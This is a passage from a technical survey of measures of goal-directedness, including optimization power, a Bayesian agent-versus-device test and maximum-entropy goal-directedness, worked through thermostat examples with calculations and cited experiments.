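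The post then lists conditions for a good measure. It should change smoothly, and it should stay the same when the utilities are shifted or rescaled. It should be zero when average utility is the same as under the default, and higher whenever average utility is higher. If a system chooses at random between two actions, its score should be the average of the scores for each. The post proves that any measure that meets all these conditions is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and multiplied by some factor. In the test room, 4 minus the mean squared error is such a measure. It gives the planner 4, the half-gain controller 3.2, the relay 2.8, the heater that stays off 2 and random action 0. These scores are sensible, but they add no information to the mean squared error. The post's last condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", is informal, so the post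 doesn't strictly prove impossibility, and it describes the result as moderately strong evidence that nothing satisfies the whole list.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the post presents, drops the averaging condition. The score is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would produce an average utility at least as high as the controller's, so a controller gets no credit for disturbing the world more than it needed to. The post measures this change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With random action as the default, the half-gain controller scores 0.98 bits, the relay 0.60, the heater that stays off 0.22 and random action 0. The planner's score is infinite because its average squared error of 0 is possible only if every nonzero error has zero probability, and the KL divergence is infinite when a change rules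 out something the default allows.

Another solution, from Yudkowsky's essay, is to score the plan instead of each outcome, by how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. This requires knowing the utility function and being able to measure a plan's consequences repeatedly. For the test room, a plan is a rule that assigns one of five actions to each of five starting errors, so there are 3,125 possible plans. No other rule does as well as the planner's, so the planner scores 11.61 bits. The half-gain rule scores 4.88 bits because 106 rules, including itself, do at least as well. The same count is 240 for the relay, which scores 3.70 bits, and 571 for the heater that stays off, which scores 2.45. This method ranks the controllers in the order of their mean squared errors and keeps every score finite. However, the analyst has to list the possible rules, and giving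 the heater more power levels would again raise the planner's score.

Yudkowsky also claimed that a high score is strong evidence that an optimization process is at work. A commenter on his essay objected that this repeats a familiar mistake in statistics. The score uses the probability of doing at least this well by default, but a test for an optimizer should compare the probability of the exact result with and without one. If every possible optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer. In the test room, a final error of one degree scores 0.94 bits, yet it proves that the planner wasn't controlling the room, because the planner never leaves an error.

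## Agent or device: which description predicts the behaviour better

An observer can compare how well two descriptions of a system predict its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. They call the system a device when the observer describes it by its input-output rule, and an agent when the observer describes it by a goal it pursues almost optimally. The result is the probability the observer should assign to the agent description after watching the system act.

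### How the test works

The observer records T steps, each consisting of a reading and the action that followed, and then does the following:

1. List the rules the system might follow, and give them prior weights that add up to 1.
2. Allow for mistakes. With probability 1 − ε the system does what the rule says, and with probability ε it does something else. Since nobody knows the error rate ε, average the probability of the record over all values from 0 to 1.
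3. Add up these averages, weighted by the priors. The sum is the device likelihood, M_d.
4. List the goals the system might have, again with prior weights. For each goal, work out the best action in every situation and treat departures from it as mistakes. If several actions tie for best, divide the probability between them. The weighted sum is the agent likelihood, M_g.
5. Start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

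probability of agent = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The paper fixes the treatment of mistakes for agents but lets the observer choose the device model. The version above treats rules and goals alike. (*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the error rate with a maximum-entropy model of behaviour.)

The average over ε has a simple formula. If there are A possible actions and a rule or goal correctly predicts k of the T steps, the record's probability is

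1 / [ (T + 1) · C(T, k) · (A − 1)^(T − k) ]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Twenty correct predictions out of 20 give 1/21. With five actions, a single wrong prediction makes the record 80 times less probable.

The natural logarithm of M_g / M_d gives the margin in nats. A margin of 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1.

### What the test found in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent model has four possible goals, one for each balloon. Their device model predicts each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front. That makes 24 situations with four moves available in each, so more than 10^14 rules are possible.

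| Behaviour of the triangle | Better description | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 19.4 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 6.85 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 11.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | 25.5 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | Agent | 34.2 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 2.5 |

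(The wall-following margin comes from the two likelihoods in the paper, which also prints 17.24 for the same comparison.)

The margin measures the evidence for the agent description, not how well the system pursues its goal. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon has a larger margin than the one that went straight to the magenta balloon, because its path was longer and harder to explain with a simple rule.

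The switching triangle counts as an agent only because the observer allowed for changes in its goal. If the agent model assumes a fixed goal, the device description predicts the same path better by almost 28 nats.

The test also can't return the verdict "neither", because its two probabilities have to add up to 1. It gives random movement a 92 percent probability of being a device, although uniform guessing would predict that movement better than either model does.

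### The thermostat's knife edge, made exact

Orseau and colleagues didn't run the test on a thermostat. They remarked informally that it is a borderline case between agent and device, and a small calculation makes this precise.

Suppose a thermostat reads only "cold" or "warm" and can only heat or cool. It could follow one of four rules: its actual rule, the reverse, always heat or always cool. Under the device description, each rule has a weight of 1/4. Under the agent description, each of N candidate setpoints has a weight of 1/N, and only the true one explains the record. An agent with a much higher setpoint would heat at both readings, and one with a much lower setpoint would cool at both.

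If the thermostat never makes a mistake, its own rule and its true setpoint both predict every action. The average over error rates is therefore the same for both and cancels. After 20 steps, half of them cold, the wrong setpoints and the "always heat" and "always cool" rules are more than 100,000 times less likely, so they hardly matter. Only the prior weights remain:

probability of agent = (1/N) / (1/N + 1/4) = 4 / (4 + N)

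The probability depends on how many candidate setpoints the observer considers. It is 0.8 with one candidate, exactly 0.5 with four, and about 0.17 with 20. Watching the thermostat for longer doesn't change the probability, because every further step confirms both descriptions equally.

This formula assumes error rates below one half. If they can go up to 1, the reversed rule also fits the thermostat perfectly, with an error rate of 1, and the probability falls to 2 / (2 + N).

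The device model from the gridworld leads to a different result because it learns separate action probabilities for each situation. If a situation occurs n times and the same one of two actions is taken each time, the model assigns that sequence of actions a probability of 1/(n + 1). After ten cold and ten warm readings, the device likelihood is 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. With five setpoints, the agent likelihood is 1/5 × 1/21, or 1/105, so the probability of an agent is 0.54. After 100 cold and 100 warm readings, the device likelihood is 1/10,201 and the agent likelihood is 1/1,005, so the probability of an agent is 0.91.

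The thermostat's probability of being an agent rises as it runs for longer, as an artefact of how many error rates each model has to learn. The device model has to learn two, one for each reading, while the agent model has to learn only one. Each unknown rate makes a model set aside some probability for mistakes that never happen, and this penalty grows with the length of the record. If the device model also distinguishes situations by the previous action, as in the gridworld, there can be four situations. With five visits to each, the probability of an agent is already 0.93 after 20 steps. If both models have a separate error rate for each reading, again below one half, the probability stops drifting and returns to 4 / (4 + N).

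### Scores in the test room

For the test room, the device list contains all 3,125 possible rules. The five candidate goals are the true setpoint and the setpoints one or two degrees to either side of it. The calculation uses one shared error rate for each rule or goal, ranging from 0 to 1 as in the paper. The record has 20 steps, and each starting error occurs four times.

Each deterministic controller follows one of the 3,125 rules perfectly, so they all have the same device likelihood, M_d = 1/3,125 × 1/21. The differences in their scores come from how well a setpoint predicts their actions.

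- **Planner.** The true setpoint predicts all 20 actions, so M_g is 1/5 × 1/21. The ratio is 625, which makes the planner an agent by 6.4 nats.
- **Relay.** The true setpoint predicts only 8 of the 20 actions, because the relay uses full power when less would do. A setpoint two degrees too warm does better, with 12, since it explains why the relay heats a room that is already at the right temperature. The relay is still a device by 16.4 nats.
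- **Half-gain controller.** No setpoint predicts more than 8 actions, and the true one predicts only 4. The controller is a device by 20.2 nats.
- **Heater off.** Each setpoint predicts 4 actions, and the heater is a device by 22.6 nats.

The goals that best fit the half-gain controller are the setpoints two degrees too warm and two degrees too cold, even though they predict none of its actions. When the error rate is close to 1, a goal whose predictions are always wrong still weakly predicts the controller's actions, because it rules out one action in five. The agent model as a whole predicts this controller only about one nat better than uniform guessing.

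The planner's margin as an agent stays at 6.4 nats as the record grows, because the device list includes its rule, which never predicts wrongly. The relay's margin as a device rises from 16 nats after 20 steps to about 41 after 40, because no goal on the list predicts its behaviour properly. An observer can therefore collect unlimited evidence against these five goals, but only limited evidence for any one of them.

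Using the gridworld's device model would move all four scores about 10 nats towards "agent", because that model has to learn separate probabilities for each of the five readings. Neither the order of the controllers nor the verdicts would change.

### A goal that includes the energy bill

The half-gain controller looks aimless because the five goals consider only the temperature. A household also pays for energy. Suppose that heating or cooling by u degrees costs 1.5u², so the controller should minimise

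(x + u)² + 1.5u²

If the room starts two degrees too warm, the total penalty is 4 for doing nothing, 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for cooling by one degree, and 6 for cooling by two. If it starts one degree too warm, the penalty is 1 for doing nothing and 1.5 for cooling by one degree. It is therefore best to cool by one degree in the first case and do nothing in the second. By symmetry the same holds for heating a cold room, so the half-gain rule is exactly optimal. Replacing the weight of 1.5 with any value between 1 and 3 gives the same result.

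An observer who considers each setpoint both with and without this energy penalty has ten candidate goals. One of them now predicts every action of the half-gain controller, whose margin becomes ln(3,125/10), or 5.7 nats in favour of "agent". Doubling the number of goals lowers the planner's margin by only ln 2, or 0.7 nats, so the two controllers tie.

The relay can be treated similarly, though with a strange goal that gives the controller a bonus of 1.5u² for using energy instead of penalising it. Full power is then the best choice at every reading, and the agent description predicts the relay's behaviour better than the device description by 3.7 nats. Two of the ten goals fit the relay, although each leaves one reading at which full heating and full cooling are equally good.

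| Controller | Five setpoints | With and without the energy price | With and without the energy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Agent, 6.4 | Agent, 5.7 | Agent, 5.7 |
| Relay | Device, 16.4 | Device, 17.1 | Agent, 3.7 |
| Half-gain proportional | Device, 20.2 | Agent, 5.7 | Device, 19.0 |
| Heater off | Device, 22.6 | Device, 16.0 | Device, 19.2 |

The behaviour is the same in every column. One could fairly object that the observer invented the last two goals to fit particular controllers, much as one can invent desires for Dennett's lectern. The energy price is at least reasonable whatever the controller, because people do pay for heating, whereas hardly anybody wants a thermostat that burns as much fuel as possible. Including the price also gives a testable prediction. If the price fell below 1/3, the best rule would be u = −x. A system that really weighed comfort against cost would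 then change its behaviour, but the half-gain controller would not.

### Kalman's question

Control engineers have studied this kind of reverse reasoning since the 1960s. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) worked back, for some simple cases, from an optimal policy and a system's constraints to the criterion the policy optimises. A year later Kalman posed the general problem of finding every performance measure for which a given control law is optimal.

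For linear systems with one control variable, Kalman showed that a stable, fixed linear control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if its "return difference" has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. The return difference measures how strongly feedback suppresses the effects of variations in a system's components. At frequencies where its absolute value is below one, feedback amplifies those effects. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) summarises the result as showing that not every stabilising law is optimal for a meaningful cost. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) turns the question into a numerical search for cost matrices that would make the law optimal. If none exist, the law isn't optimal for any quadratic cost.

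A version of the test room without rounding or power limits shows what such a restriction means. Let the controller apply u = −kx, so that each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. The error dies away for any gain k between 0 and 2. Now suppose the goal is to minimise the sum of x² + ru² over all future steps, where r is the energy price. The standard equations for this problem give

r = (1 − k) / k²

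A gain of 1/2 is optimal when the penalty on energy use is 2, and a gain of 1 is optimal when there is no penalty. A gain of 1.5 requires a penalty of about −0.22. Gains between 1 and 2 stabilise the room but overshoot the setpoint at every step, and they make sense only if the goal rewards energy use. The relay's behaviour also made sense only under this odd goal.

A richer class of costs removes the restriction. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, allow "cross terms", which multiply the state by the action. They prove that every stabilising linear controller is then optimal for some positive quadratic cost, and in fact for infinitely many. One of their proofs starts from a cost that, in the test room, would be

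(u + kx)²

This quantity is zero exactly when the controller follows its rule. It is almost uninformative as a description of a goal, because it contains the whole rule.

Zanon and Bemporad wanted the result because engineers often have a well-tuned linear controller and want a planner that behaves identically until it reaches a limit on, say, temperature or power. In one example they match a PID controller by treating the accumulated error as part of the state. The original gains can be matched without cross terms, but a second set of gains, also stabilising, needs them.

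"Optimal for some cost function" is therefore too weak a standard for the Bayesian test, because nearly every sensible linear controller meets it once the cost functions are flexible enough. The standard should be whether the cost function is simpler to specify than the rule it explains.

### Controllers with memory

A PI controller sums past errors, so it can respond differently to the same reading at different times. The device model used for the test room can't represent this, because each of its 3,125 rules assigns one action to each current error.

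Take the earlier example of a cold day with a load of −1 and add a warm day with a load of 1, each lasting ten steps. The PI controller starts each day at the setpoint with no accumulated error. On the cold day its readings and actions are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The warm day is the same with the signs reversed. Over both days, an error of 0 leads to heating six times, cooling six times and no action twice. No rule based on the current error can predict more than 10 of the 20 actions.

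The next table compares several descriptions of this record. Each figure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the description assigns to the 20 actions, so lower is better. Uniform guessing scores 32.2.

| Description | Type | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule based on the current error | Device | 31.6 |
| Any rule based on the current error and the previous action | Device | 23.3 |
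| Any rule based on the current and accumulated errors | Device | 17.2 |
| PI rules with each gain equal to 0, ½ or 1 | Device | 5.2 |
| Five setpoints, ignoring the load | Agent | 32.5 |
| Five setpoints, estimating the load from the last step | Agent | 18.7 |

An observer who compares the first device model with the agent that estimates the load will conclude, by a margin of 13 nats, that the PI controller is an agent. That agent expects the load to be the same as on the previous step. It predicts 16 of the 20 actions, missing only the two steps each day on which the PI controller responds more weakly than it should. But the margin comes mostly from comparing an agent model that has a memory with a device model that has none. If the device model can also use the accumulated error, the device description wins by 1.5 nats. If the observer considers only nine PI rules, the device description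 wins by more than 13 nats.

Orseau and colleagues' general definition avoids the problem, because it lets a device's output depend on the entire history of inputs and outputs. Their gridworld model remembers only the last move, which is enough for following walls but not for integral control. An observer who restricts the device model further than the controller itself will mistake memory for purpose. (McGregor and colleagues describe related work that interprets a system's internal states as beliefs, which one could try with the accumulated error.)

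### Which rules and goals deserve more weight

Giving all 3,125 rules equal weight makes the planner look more like an agent than it should. Its rule, u = −x, is much simpler than most of the others, which assign unrelated actions to neighbouring temperatures. If the observer instead gives half of the device weight to four proportional rules with gains of 0, ½, 1 and 2, and spreads the other half over all 3,125, the planner's odds of being an agent fall from 625 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, which is close to even, like the thermostat's.

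Orseau and colleagues suggest a more principled choice, the Solomonoff prior, which gives a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to a rule that takes ℓ bits to write as a computer program. This favours simple rules and includes every computable device. It also limits how far the agent description can outscore the device description. One possible program is an interpreter that works out the best actions for a given goal, so an observer can describe any computable agent as a device by adding that interpreter to the agent's description. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the agent description can't score higher by much more than 693 nats, however long the record.

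This prior ignores the time a program needs. Orseau and colleagues also consider the "speed prior", which penalises slow programs, but it creates the opposite problem. It penalises a device for the time spent on planning but doesn't penalise the agent model for the same computation, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, which changes their weights from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). The factor of two is one possible correction, and they don't derive it from anything more basic.

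The choice of goals raises a harder problem. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment. One can always say the system believes that any other action would make success impossible. They present this as a challenge to the Bayesian test, since being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from anything else.

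The test's prior weights can address part of the challenge. If the observer lists a separate goal, "do what this rule says", for each of the 3,125 rules, every deterministic controller in the test room gets even odds of being an agent. This removes the evidence that the planner is an agent, though it doesn't make the devices count as agents. The test can identify an agent only if the observer considers far fewer goals than rules, or gives some goals much more weight than others.

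A preference for simplicity doesn't settle which goal is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which is any procedure, however irrational, that turns a reward into actions. They show that some of the simplest divisions are useless. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. Another reverses both the reward and the planner, so a thermostat that competently keeps a room at 20 °C behaves just like one that aims to avoid 20 °C and always chooses the worst action for that aim. The two explanations are about equally complex. Assuming that the thermostat errs less than half the time excludes the second, but the observer can't learn this assumption about rationality from the thermostat's behaviour.

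A later variant of the test tries to avoid choosing particular goals by drawing them at random. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, divide the probability of getting a policy by optimising a random reward by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. The test room is small enough to calculate this ratio exactly, and the result depends on what the rewards apply to:

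- **Each final temperature has its own random reward.** The planner's rule is optimal when an error of 0 has the highest reward of the nine possible final errors, which happens one time in nine. Its ratio is 3,125/9, or about 347. The relay, the half-gain controller and the heater that stays off all get 0, because their choices contradict one another. The half-gain controller, for instance, prefers an error of −1 to 0 when it starts at −2, but prefers 0 to −1 when it starts at 0.
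- **Each combination of starting error and action has its own random reward.** Every rule is then equally likely to be optimal, and all four controllers get a ratio of 1.

Xu and Rivera's basic definition uses the second kind of reward. In their environments, though, an action can also affect later steps, which makes some policies optimal more often than others. Because they can't list every reward function in larger environments, they train a classifier to estimate the ratio. In one check, they altered 70 to 80 actions of a simulated taxi's policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the damaged policy about as goal-directed as the original, which they count as evidence against the classifier.

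## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness: how far a goal predicts the actions

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares a goal's predictions with random guesses, rather than with a rule's predictions as the Bayesian test does. Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt define it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, building, like Orseau and colleagues, on Dennett's intentional stance. The thermostat is a borderline case under the Bayesian test, but it can get the highest possible score under MEG, even though a simple rule may predict its actions just as well as a goal does.

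### From a goal to a prediction

The goal "keep the room at 20 °C" tells an observer what a perfect controller would do, but not what a mediocre one would do. MEG therefore allows for every level of success that a controller could reach:

1. Choose a utility function and list the available actions.
2. For each average utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
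3. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts the controller, meaning that it gives the controller's actions the highest average log-probability.
4. Subtract the average log-probability of a uniform guess.

The most random policy assumes nothing about the controller except how well it performs. Gleave and Toyer (2022) add in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that predicting with this policy also gives the smallest expected loss if an adversary can choose any behaviour that fits the known facts.

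For one decision with A available actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ log π_β(u | x) − log(1/A) ]

where the average runs over the readings x that the controller meets and the actions u that it takes. The policies from step 2 have what physicists call the Boltzmann form:

π_β(u | x) = exp(β · U(x, u)) / Σ exp(β · U(x, u′))

Here U(x, u) is the expected utility of action u at reading x, the sum runs over all available actions u′, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the best action. When β is negative, worse actions are more likely.

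Suppose a thermostat reads "cold" or "warm", can only heat or cool, and chooses the right action 80 percent of the time. The right action has a utility of 1 and the wrong one −1. The Boltzmann policy then chooses the right action with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which is 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the thermostat scores 0.19 nats. If it always chose the right action, β would grow without limit, the log-probability would approach 0 and the score would be 0.69 nats. The paper gives the same figures for a mouse that moves towards or away from some cheese. Being right 80 percent of the time therefore gives about 28 percent of the maximum score.

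### Three proved properties

Multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score. β has to be fitted so that the scale of the utilities doesn't matter. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect thermostat would look more goal-directed just because the analyst had used larger numbers. Its actions would have an average log-probability of −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2.

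The score lies between zero and the sum of log A over all decisions. Random action scores zero, and a controller that always takes the only best action gets the maximum. The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for a goal-directed policy over a random one.

The score is also zero for any utility that the controller can't affect. A thermostat whose wire to the heater has come loose scores zero for room temperature, however sensibly it switches. Every other behaviour would also score zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, so a zero score doesn't distinguish an aimless device from a disconnected one.

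### Scores in the test room

In the test room, the utility is minus the squared final error. To fit β for the half-gain controller, we can use the fact that the best-predicting policy has the same average utility as the controller. The controller's mean squared error is 0.8. The Boltzmann policy's is 1.22 at β = 0.3 and 0.58 at β = 0.7, and it reaches 0.80 at about β = 0.49. At that value, the policy makes these predictions:

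| Starting error | What the half-gain controller does | Predicted probability | Gain over a guess of 0.20 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or 2 | Reduces the error to one degree | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| −1 or 1 | Nothing | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 0 | Nothing | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Two starts in five belong to the first row, two to the second and one to the third, so the average gain is 0.66 bits. The same procedure gives the other scores:

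| Controller | Mean squared error | Fitted β | MEG (nats) | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | No limit | 1.61 | 2.32 |
| Half-gain proportional | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Relay | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Heater off | 2 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Random action | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heater that stays off gets a positive score because leaving the room alone is better, on average, than changing its temperature at random.

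The order matches the order of the mean squared errors because the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula is −β times the squared error, minus a term that depends only on the starting error. The average therefore depends on the controller only through its mean squared error. For example, a planner that does nothing when the room is two degrees too warm, but otherwise works perfectly, has a mean squared error of 4/5. It gets the same score as the half-gain controller, although the two act alike at only one of the five readings.

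The same is true over many steps. In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the average log-probability of a whole run equals its average total reward minus a quantity that the starting state determines. Once the analyst has fixed the utility function, the room and the list of actions, MEG converts performance into units of evidence and uses nothing else about the behaviour. (Garrabrant's measure is closely related, but it takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and over outcomes instead of actions.)

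In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object to measures of this kind, including MEG, because performance depends on ability as well as effort. Everitt also co-authored the MEG paper. The newer measure is the system's average performance minus that of random action, divided by the best performance possible with the system's abilities minus that of random action. If every controller in the test room could in principle follow any rule, the planner would get 1, the half-gain controller 0.8, the relay 0.7 and the heater that stays off 0.5. But if the relay's hardware allows only full heating and full cooling, no rule could do better than the relay does, so it also gets 1. This second score seems fairer, but the analyst now has to decide what counts as an ability. A thermostat's abilities can be read from its wiring diagram, but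 Everitt and colleagues had to estimate those of language models from separate, simpler tasks.

### Computing the score over many steps

When an action affects later readings, the analyst can't judge it by its immediate result alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses a method called soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. The value of an action at the last step is its expected utility. At each earlier step t it is

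Q_t(x, u) = average of [ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_(t+1)(x′, u′)) ]

where U_t is the utility gained at that step, x′ is the next reading and the sum runs over the next actions u′. Ordinary planning would use the value of the best next action in place of the logarithm. The logarithm gives nearly the same number when β is large, but when β is small it allows for mistakes in later steps.

The whole algorithm is then a loop:

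1. Start with any β and compute the values Q.
2. Form the policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(β · Q).
3. Compare its average total utility with the controller's. Raise β if the controller does better, and lower it if the controller does worse.
4. Repeat until the two agree, then compute the score.

Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the search for the best β can't get stuck at a lower peak. For a perfect controller the best β is infinite, so the search only approaches the correct score.

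When the test room runs for two steps without disturbance, the planner's score depends on whether the error counts after each step or only at the end. If it counts after each step, only one action is best each time, and the planner takes it both times and scores 4.64 bits. If only the final error counts, several first actions are equally good, because the second action can still correct any error of up to two degrees. Three of the five first actions are equally good when the room starts 2 degrees from the setpoint, four when it starts 1 degree away, and all five when it starts at the setpoint. The planner's first action then adds only 0.42 bits on average, for a total of 2.75 bits.

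The loop in step 3 uses the results of policies the controller doesn't follow, so a log of temperatures and switch positions is not enough to compute MEG. The analyst also needs a model of the room or permission to experiment with the heater.

### Power levels, wiring and time steps

The relay uses only two of the five power levels. If the analyst lists only those two as possible actions, the relay's score rises from 0.44 to 0.80 bits. At four of the five starting errors, full power in the relay's direction is now the better of the two actions, so each of those errors scores one bit. At the setpoint, heating and cooling are equally bad, so the goal doesn't help predict the action. The maximum score also falls from 2.32 bits to 1, so the relay goes from 19 percent of the maximum to 80 percent with no change in its behaviour.

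Finer power levels mainly raise the planner's score. If the heater-cooler could also change the temperature in half-degree steps, there would be nine levels. The planner would score 3.17 bits for the same actions as before, while the half-gain controller's score would fall from 0.66 to 0.63. A perfect controller's score rises with each extra level it doesn't use, but an imperfect controller also has more good actions that it fails to take.

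Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, found a similar sensitivity in reinforcement learning. The number of actions doesn't affect ordinary methods but can severely affect methods that reward randomness. They note that setting one temperature (the inverse of β) for each task can avoid the problem, but not if the number of actions varies between situations. MEG already fits β to each controller, but its baseline, the uniform guess, still depends on the list of actions. When two controllers have different hardware, it is safest to score both with the same list and to report it.

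Suppose an installer wires the relay backwards, so that it heats a warm room and cools a cold one. Its mean squared error is 10.8, far worse than random action, but its score is 2.12 bits, nearly five times that of the correctly wired relay. The backwards relay takes the most harmful action at every reading, and a strongly negative β predicts this almost perfectly. The score falls short of the maximum only because heating and cooling are equally harmful at the setpoint. The planner's score rises for the same reason if somebody swaps heating and cooling without updating its model. It reaches 0.56 bits, which is also higher than the correctly wired relay's score.

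The paper defends this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the performance is to be accidental, and that consistent failure isn't accidental. It also offers a signed variant, which makes the score negative whenever average utility is lower than under random action. The backwards relay then scores −2.12 bits and the misinformed planner −0.56, while the scores in the table above stay the same. The signed variant is better for controllers because the unsigned one doesn't distinguish a thermostat that holds 20 °C from one that avoids it.

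Shorter time steps raise the total score because they add decisions. If one action is clearly right at each reading, the perfect two-action thermostat scores 16.6 nats a day with one decision an hour and 998 with one a minute. A thermostat that decides every minute but is right only 80 percent of the time scores 278 nats, far more than the perfect hourly one. Dividing by the number of decisions gives the earlier figures of 0.69 nats per decision for the perfect thermostat and 0.19 for the one that is right 80 percent of the time.

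### Which outcomes may count as the goal

When the goal is unknown, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* has the analyst choose target variables, such as the final temperature, and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. This score can reflect patterns that the mean squared error misses. With the final temperature as the target, the half-gain controller's score rises from 0.66 to 1.11 bits. The utility function that gives the higher score ranks a one-degree error in either direction above no error, because the controller ends one degree off four times in five.

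The choice of target can also reverse the order of the controllers. All scores in this table are in bits:

| Controller | Squared error | Any goal for the final temperature | Any goal for the action | Any goal for the reading and the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Half-gain proportional | 0.66 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 2.32 |
| Relay | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 2.32 |
| Heater off | 0.19 | 0.46 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
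| Random action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If utility depends only on the action, the predictions are the same at every reading. They are perfect for a heater that always stays off but useless for the planner, because it uses each of the five power levels equally often. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about a broken thermostat that always outputs "20°", which one could describe as having the goal of outputting exactly that.

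If utility can depend on the reading as well, every deterministic controller gets the maximum score. The analyst can assign a utility of 1 to the action that the controller's rule prescribes at each reading and 0 to all others. The goal is then a copy of the rule, as in Zanon and Bemporad's cost functions with cross terms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that deterministic policies are always maximally goal-directed towards their own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. It addresses this by leaving actions out of the targets, so that a goal has to be about the world.

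Energy use is a difficult case because it is a fact about the world that almost reveals the action. With the energy price from the Bayesian test, the half-gain rule is the only optimal one and scores 2.32 bits. But if the analyst accepts any utility function of final temperature and energy use, the relay and the heater that stays off also score 2.32 bits. The relay's goal, for example, would be to reach certain temperatures at full power. Energy is therefore a fair target as long as the analyst fixes its price before watching the controller, for instance from the household's tariff.

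The analyst can also choose a target too far downstream. The paper proves that if the heater affects the occupants' comfort only through the room's temperature, the controller is at least as goal-directed towards temperature as towards comfort, provided that any utility function of either is allowed. So the analyst need not trace the thermostat's effects beyond temperature. But if the analyst leaves out the variable that the controller regulates, the score may be misleadingly low. The paper concludes that a low score means a lack of evidence for goals, and that the system may still have them.

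### The CliffWorld experiments

The only published tests of MEG appear to be two small experiments in the original paper. They use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which a program moves from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30 percent chance of pushing the program one extra square towards the cliff. The goal square is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The paper scored each policy both for this known reward and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find. The MEG scores are in nats.

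The first experiment mixed random moves into the policy. The known-reward score was 2.4 with 10 percent random moves, 0.20 with 50 percent, and close to zero with more. The neural network's scores were much higher but also fell, from 26.1 at 10 percent to 2.9 at 50 percent. The gap fits the earlier result that the known-reward score depends only on total reward. A few random steps beside a cliff greatly reduce that total, even though most moves remain easy to predict.

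In the second experiment, the paper widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time:

| Squares in the goal | Known reward | Neural network's best utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper's explanation is that an easier goal gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit because more policies do well at it. The optimal policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal continues to predict it well. The known-reward scores do drop by about half, but they rise again at four squares, which the explanation doesn't cover. In the one-square row, the network's score is lower than the true reward's, so the network missed at least one better utility function. The paper warns that the search for a utility function may stop at a local maximum and so gives only a lower bound.

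The test room shows the same effect without any approximation. If a final error of up to one degree counts as success and a larger one as failure, the planner's score falls from 2.32 to 0.97 bits. The half-gain controller also scores 0.97 bits, because it too always succeeds at this easier goal.

Later experiments have used other measures. Xu and Rivera tested classifiers for their own ratio, and Everitt and colleagues tested theirs on language models that stacked blocks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites MEG but reports how often a language model's moves through a maze were optimal and how far its choices differed from an optimal policy's. One of the mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards it.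 A MEG score for reaching the exit would treat the wrong moves as random mistakes, although the goal of reaching the key would predict most of them.

### Dependence on the situations visited

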